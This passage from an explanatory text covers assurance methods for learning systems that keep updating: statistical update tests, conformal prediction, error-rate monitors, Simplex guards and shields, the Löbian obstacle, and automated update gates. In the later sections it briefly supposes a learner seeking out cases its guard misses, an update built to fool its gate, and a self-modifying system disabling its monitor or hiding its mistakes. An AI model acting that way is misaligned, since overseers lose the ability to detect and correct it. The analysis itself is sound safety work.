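| **Total for 1,000 updates** | **350 million** | **14.8 million** |

A single hospital could not update its program nightly, even on the less demanding schedule. The hospital in the earlier example took about 126 X-rays a day, so it would need more than four months to collect 16,800. It could not reuse old ones, because a developer who keeps adjusting a program until it passes a fixed set of X-rays may end up with one that works on those X-rays but not on the next patients'.

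### Updating only when the evidence is good enough

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues described a family of learning algorithms with this kind of test built in. The user states a safety constraint and a tolerable error probability, δ. For the X-ray program, the constraint might be that it misses at most 2 per cent of collapsed lungs, and δ might be 5 per cent.

1. Split the data into two parts. Train a candidate version on one part and keep the other hidden from the training.
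2. Run the candidate on the m hidden cases and record its miss rate.
3. Add a margin for bad luck. One simple choice, from Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln(1/δ)/2m).
4. If the miss rate plus the margin is at most 2 per cent, install the candidate. Otherwise report "no solution found" and keep the old version.

With 10,000 hidden cases, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A candidate that missed 0.5 per cent of them would pass, but one that missed 1 per cent would fail, although its true miss rate is probably well within the limit. With 40,000 cases the margin halves, and a candidate that missed 1 per cent would pass too. If the developer divided her 5 per cent equally among 1,000 updates, the margin for 10,000 cases would be 2.2 points, and even a candidate with no misses would fail. Bounds designed for rare events give smaller margins, but those margins also widen as δ shrinks.

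The algorithm is guaranteed to install a bad candidate at most 5 per cent of the time, but fewer than 95 per cent of the installed versions may be good. Suppose that 99 per cent of candidates violate the constraint, that 5 per cent of these pass the test by luck, and that every good candidate passes. About 83 per cent of the installed versions would then be bad, even though the test rejects 95 per cent of bad candidates, because training so rarely produces a good one.

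Thomas and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated insulin pump, where a new dosing rule would have led to different doses from those in the records. The algorithm has to give more weight to records whose doses match what the new rule would have given. If the two rules differ a lot, few records get much weight and the margin grows, so the method favours small changes.

### A frequency that holds for any data

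Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, provided that new cases are exchangeable with old ones. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès removed that condition in 2021 with adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a setting, a, after each case. Raising a makes the sets smaller. For a target miss rate of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.01, the method works as follows.

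1. Start with a = 0.05 and return a set for the first case.
2. Find out the right answer.
3. If the set missed it, lower a by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger. If the set contained it, raise a by 0.0005.

Nineteen hits therefore cancel one miss. If misses came more often than one in 20 for long enough, a would fall below zero. Below zero, the method returns every possible answer, which cannot miss, so a rises again. If a goes above 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so a falls. This keeps a between about −0.01 and 1.01, which limits how far the share of misses can be from the 5 per cent target. After T cases, the difference is at most 0.96/(0.01T), or 96/T. That is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about one point after 10,000.

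This argument uses no probabilities. It holds if the hospital opens a children's ward, if the program changes every night, and even if an enemy chooses the patients. The result is as certain as Hoare's proof of the division program, but it guarantees a relative frequency of failure. Someone who rejects failure rates because software is deterministic has no reason to reject this failure rate.

However, the guarantee is weak in other ways. A program that returned every possible answer for 19 patients and an empty set for the twentieth would have exactly the right error rate but be useless. The method also needs to be given the right answer after each case, and it improves only by reacting to its own mistakes. This may be acceptable for a medical adviser whose sets a doctor reviews, but not for a flight control system, because after the first catastrophic miss there would be no later cases in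 which to correct the error.

### Detecting a rise in risk

A hospital could instead leave the program alone and watch its miss rate. Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually produce a false alarm, but sequential tests allow for continual checking. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed using them to track the error rate of a model in use and raise an alarm only when that rate becomes harmfully high.

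One such test works like a series of bets against the program. Suppose the tolerated miss rate is 2 per cent and a gambler starts with £1. His money doubles after each miss, and after each correct reading he keeps 0.96/0.98 of it, or about 98 per cent. If the true miss rate is 2 per cent, the bets are fair, since 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. If the true rate is lower, he loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler with fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the hospital can raise the alarm at £20 and have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, however long it watches.

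If the miss rate is 4 per cent from the start, the alarm goes off after about 380 cases on average; at 6 per cent, it goes off after about 135. The calculation still holds if the program changes every night, as long as its miss rate on each new case, given everything that came before, is no more than 2 per cent. A long good period slows the test down. After 1,000 cases at 2 per cent, the gambler typically has less than a penny left, and a rise to 4 per cent would take about 1,200 cases to detect instead of 380. Engineers can top up his money at intervals, but then they can no longer promise that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5 per cent.

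These tests depend on knowing which readings were wrong, which may be discovered late or never. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) estimates the risk without that information. Its example is an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway using a neural network, which estimates the distance from the centreline from camera images. A separate statistical model uses the images, the network's estimates and the way the aircraft moves to continually calculate the probability that the aircraft is really within two metres of the line. It can also forecast that probability a short time ahead. When an image looks unlike the training data, the model no longer counts it as good evidence of the aircraft's position.

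This gives a warning before a failure, but its accuracy depends on the model, which the researchers fitted to a flight simulator. The network in their experiments did not learn during operation. Asaadi and colleagues point out that if it did, it could invalidate an already accepted assurance case. They would update the written argument between missions, not during them.

### A fixed guard around a changing learner

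All these methods accept some failures. A runtime guard can support an absolute claim, because engineers can prove a property of the guard without proving anything about the learner. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a switch hands control to a simple, well-verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

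For example, a learned controller might choose a warehouse robot's speed ten times a second, and the robot must never hit a wall. The robot can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² and brake at 2 m/s². If it is moving at 2 m/s, it could travel at most 0.205 metres in the next tenth of a second and reach 2.1 m/s. It would then need another 1.10 metres to stop. At that speed, the switch therefore lets the learned controller act only if the wall is at least 1.31 metres away, and otherwise applies the brakes.

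Suppose the robot has room to stop now. If the switch lets the learned controller act, the robot will still have room to stop a tenth of a second later, whatever the controller does. If the switch applies the brakes, the robot stops in time. So a robot that starts with room to stop always has it. This proof would still hold if the learned controller changed every night for years or output random numbers, so there is no e to accumulate from one update to the next.

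In reinforcement learning, a system that keeps a safety rule from being broken while another system learns is called a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues showed in 2018 how to calculate a shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The calculation starts with the states that break the rule and works backwards.

Suppose the robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and uses one unit of charge for every square it moves or minute it waits. A robot with no charge, one square from the charger, has already broken the rule. A robot two squares away with one unit has not yet broken it but will whatever it does, so the calculation marks that state as unsafe too. Repeating this step until nothing changes leaves only the states in which the charge is at least the distance to the charger. The shield then blocks any action that could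 lead outside these states. Because the shield works from the start of training, the robot can learn by trial and error without ever running out of charge away from the charger.

Like any proof, both depend on assumptions. If the floor is wet, for example, the robot may brake at less than 2 m/s². But an assessor only has to establish these assumptions once, unless an update changes them, such as by teaching the robot a new route across the loading bay.

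A guard that is very reliable but not perfect gives less protection against a changing learner. Suppose a guard fails to stop one dangerous action in 10,000. If the learner attempts one such action every 1,000 hours, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. If an update makes it attempt one every hour, the rate rises to 10⁻⁴ per hour, even though the guard hasn't changed. A learner rewarded for finishing quickly may also find the cases the guard misses, and its inputs to the guard then resemble an attacker's more than a random sample. This is a strong reason to make guards simple enough to have a good chance of being perfect.

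### The case for trusting the guard

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, long-standing contributors to the probabilistic view, centre their approach to AI on guards. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), they argue that engineers can support very strong claims about ordinary software only because they understand how it works. Nobody understands a trained network well enough for that, so they would claim little or nothing for the network and base assurance on simpler components around it. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

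In the two-page position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and want developers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely".

Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate the aircraft and turn it back, so the guard that keeps it inside needs no machine learning. Sometimes engineers can change the job to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus does not need to recognise pedestrians if it runs on its own fenced track.

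The main limit of this approach on public roads is that a guard can check a planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion only if it has the positions of other road users, which usually come from a neural network. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect guard would not have braked if it had relied on the same information.

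The guard could use simpler sensing of its own, such as radar linked to emergency braking. Engineers may be able to verify such a guard, but it is crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which emergency braking on current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard would brake hard for harmless objects.

One proposal is to copy nuclear plants, where a limitation system acts before the shutdown system has to. In a car, an additional safety system with its own learned perception would prevent most emergencies, and the simple guard would handle the rest. The additional system needs only modest assurance, because its job is to make hard braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The strong claim still depends on the simple guard, so the additional system makes the car more pleasant to use but doesn't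 allow anyone to rule out more accidents.

The problem is worse for general-purpose assistants. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is hard to specify for many of the tasks people give language models, and that the checker will probably have to be another AI system. They want the checker to differ in design from the system it checks and to be demonstrably more reliable. But if developers retrain the checker too, its updates accumulate risk just as the learner's do, and it no longer has the advantage of being fixed.

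### Systems that rewrite themselves

The risk of accumulation is greatest for a system that redesigns itself, because each version determines the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). For such a system's goals to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a million changes, each change can have at most about a one in 100 million chance of corrupting them. No feasible amount of testing would show that each change meets this limit.

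Yudkowsky thought that an AI system might stay stable through any number of changes to itself if it could prove each one correct. No general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will multiply correctly, but engineers build chips that do, because they "deliberately use designs that they can understand". They also use machine-checked proofs, in which the ten-billionth step is as reliable as the tenth. The AI system's proofs would cover what it is trying to do, since nobody could prove how its actions would turn out in the world.

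The reasoning about a possibly perfect program also applies here. If one checker approves every change, all the changes are correct provided that the checker is sound and the specification is right. An assessor who is 99.9 per cent sure that both conditions hold can be just as sure that a million changes are all correct. This supports Yudkowsky's preference for proof over testing, but it also means that a million changes do not need a million separate guarantees.

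The difficulty comes when the system replaces the checker too. Suppose it accepts only what it can prove in some formal system T, and would build a successor that acts on proofs in T. To approve the successor in general, it must prove that whatever T proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. If T proved its own soundness, it would therefore also prove that 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, the system can approve only a successor whose reasoning is weaker than its own, and that successor can approve only one that is weaker still.

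Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains their two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also mentions simpler ways around the obstacle, such as using the successor only as an assistant that proves theorems, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, then presents two that avoid the obstacle.

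The obstacle therefore affects agents that must endorse reasoning as strong as their own, not self-modifying systems in general. It doesn't affect a machine that is allowed to rewrite everything except its checker. Such a machine is a learner with a fixed guard, and its designers must make sure it can't change the guard by some other route.

Another line of work tries to remove an agent's incentive to modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines ways of valuing the future under which every optimal plan leaves the agent's behaviour essentially unmodified. An earlier result had shown only that at least one optimal plan does this. The 2016 result is absolute, but it applies only to ideal agents that plan perfectly, so it does not cover trained networks.

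*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to the emphasis on proof. An agent that proves things about its surroundings has to assume prior probabilities about them, so its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. The objection is sound for claims about the world, but the book accepts that it doesn't apply to proofs in pure mathematics. A proof that new code computes the same function as old code is much closer to mathematics than a proof that the code will be good for people.

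### When software approves the updates

Automated AI research makes the question more practical. In some research pipelines, a language model proposes ideas and writes code, and another program reviews the results. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines automated gates of this kind, which decide whether to accept an update. It proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

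The proof constructs an update that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the update's own code. The update behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Keeping the gate secret makes such an update harder to write but does not stop it from existing. Randomising the gate does not solve the problem either, because no randomised gate can keep its chance of error below one third on every possible update. The result does not apply to the method of Thomas and colleagues, because that method assesses only the failure rate on a sample of cases that each come to an end.

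The theorem is less damaging to dependability than it sounds. A gate that rejects every update never accepts a bad one, and neither does a gate that requires a proof of improvement, if its proof system is sound. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, uses the second kind of gate. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements, but these misses limit performance and don't count as failures.

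A second result in the paper is more worrying because it involves no trickery. Real gates run tests with a time limit. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but none within the limit. Each update lets it solve one more task in time but makes it unable to solve another at all.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
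| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate judges every update correctly by its own measure, yet each one makes the system worse by the measure that matters. An error budget would not help, because the gate makes no errors to limit. With e at one in 1,000, a system has a fair chance of surviving many updates, but here the loss is certain from the first one. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit, which would reveal the slow successes that the system had lost. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of these checks.

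Their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because they cover only procedures that a computer can carry out alone. People could still misjudge updates, and a person who sees only the test scores would approve all five updates in the table.

### Breaking the chain

The 37 per cent figure at the start of this section applies if nobody repairs a break. Suppose each update still has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the property, but monitoring gives a broken system a 50 per cent chance of repair at each later update. In the long run, the property is then broken only about 0.2 per cent of the time, however many updates there are. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults greatly improves the long-run safety of aircraft, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

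Correction is a good answer to the claim that every update in a long chain must be nearly perfect, as long as people can notice a break, survive it and undo it. A self-modifying system might break in a way that prevents correction, for example by disabling the monitor or hiding its mistakes. If one update in 1,000 causes a break and one break in 100 is of this kind, each update has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an irreparable break. Correction then allows a hundred times as many updates at the same risk, but the risk still accumulates. The system has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 updates without an irreparable break, but only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100,000.

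Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction. They rely on recovery for failures that society can absorb and learn from, but say that it does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible. For existential risks, they suggest the required failure rate might be as low as 10⁻¹², a thousandth of the figure for airliners.
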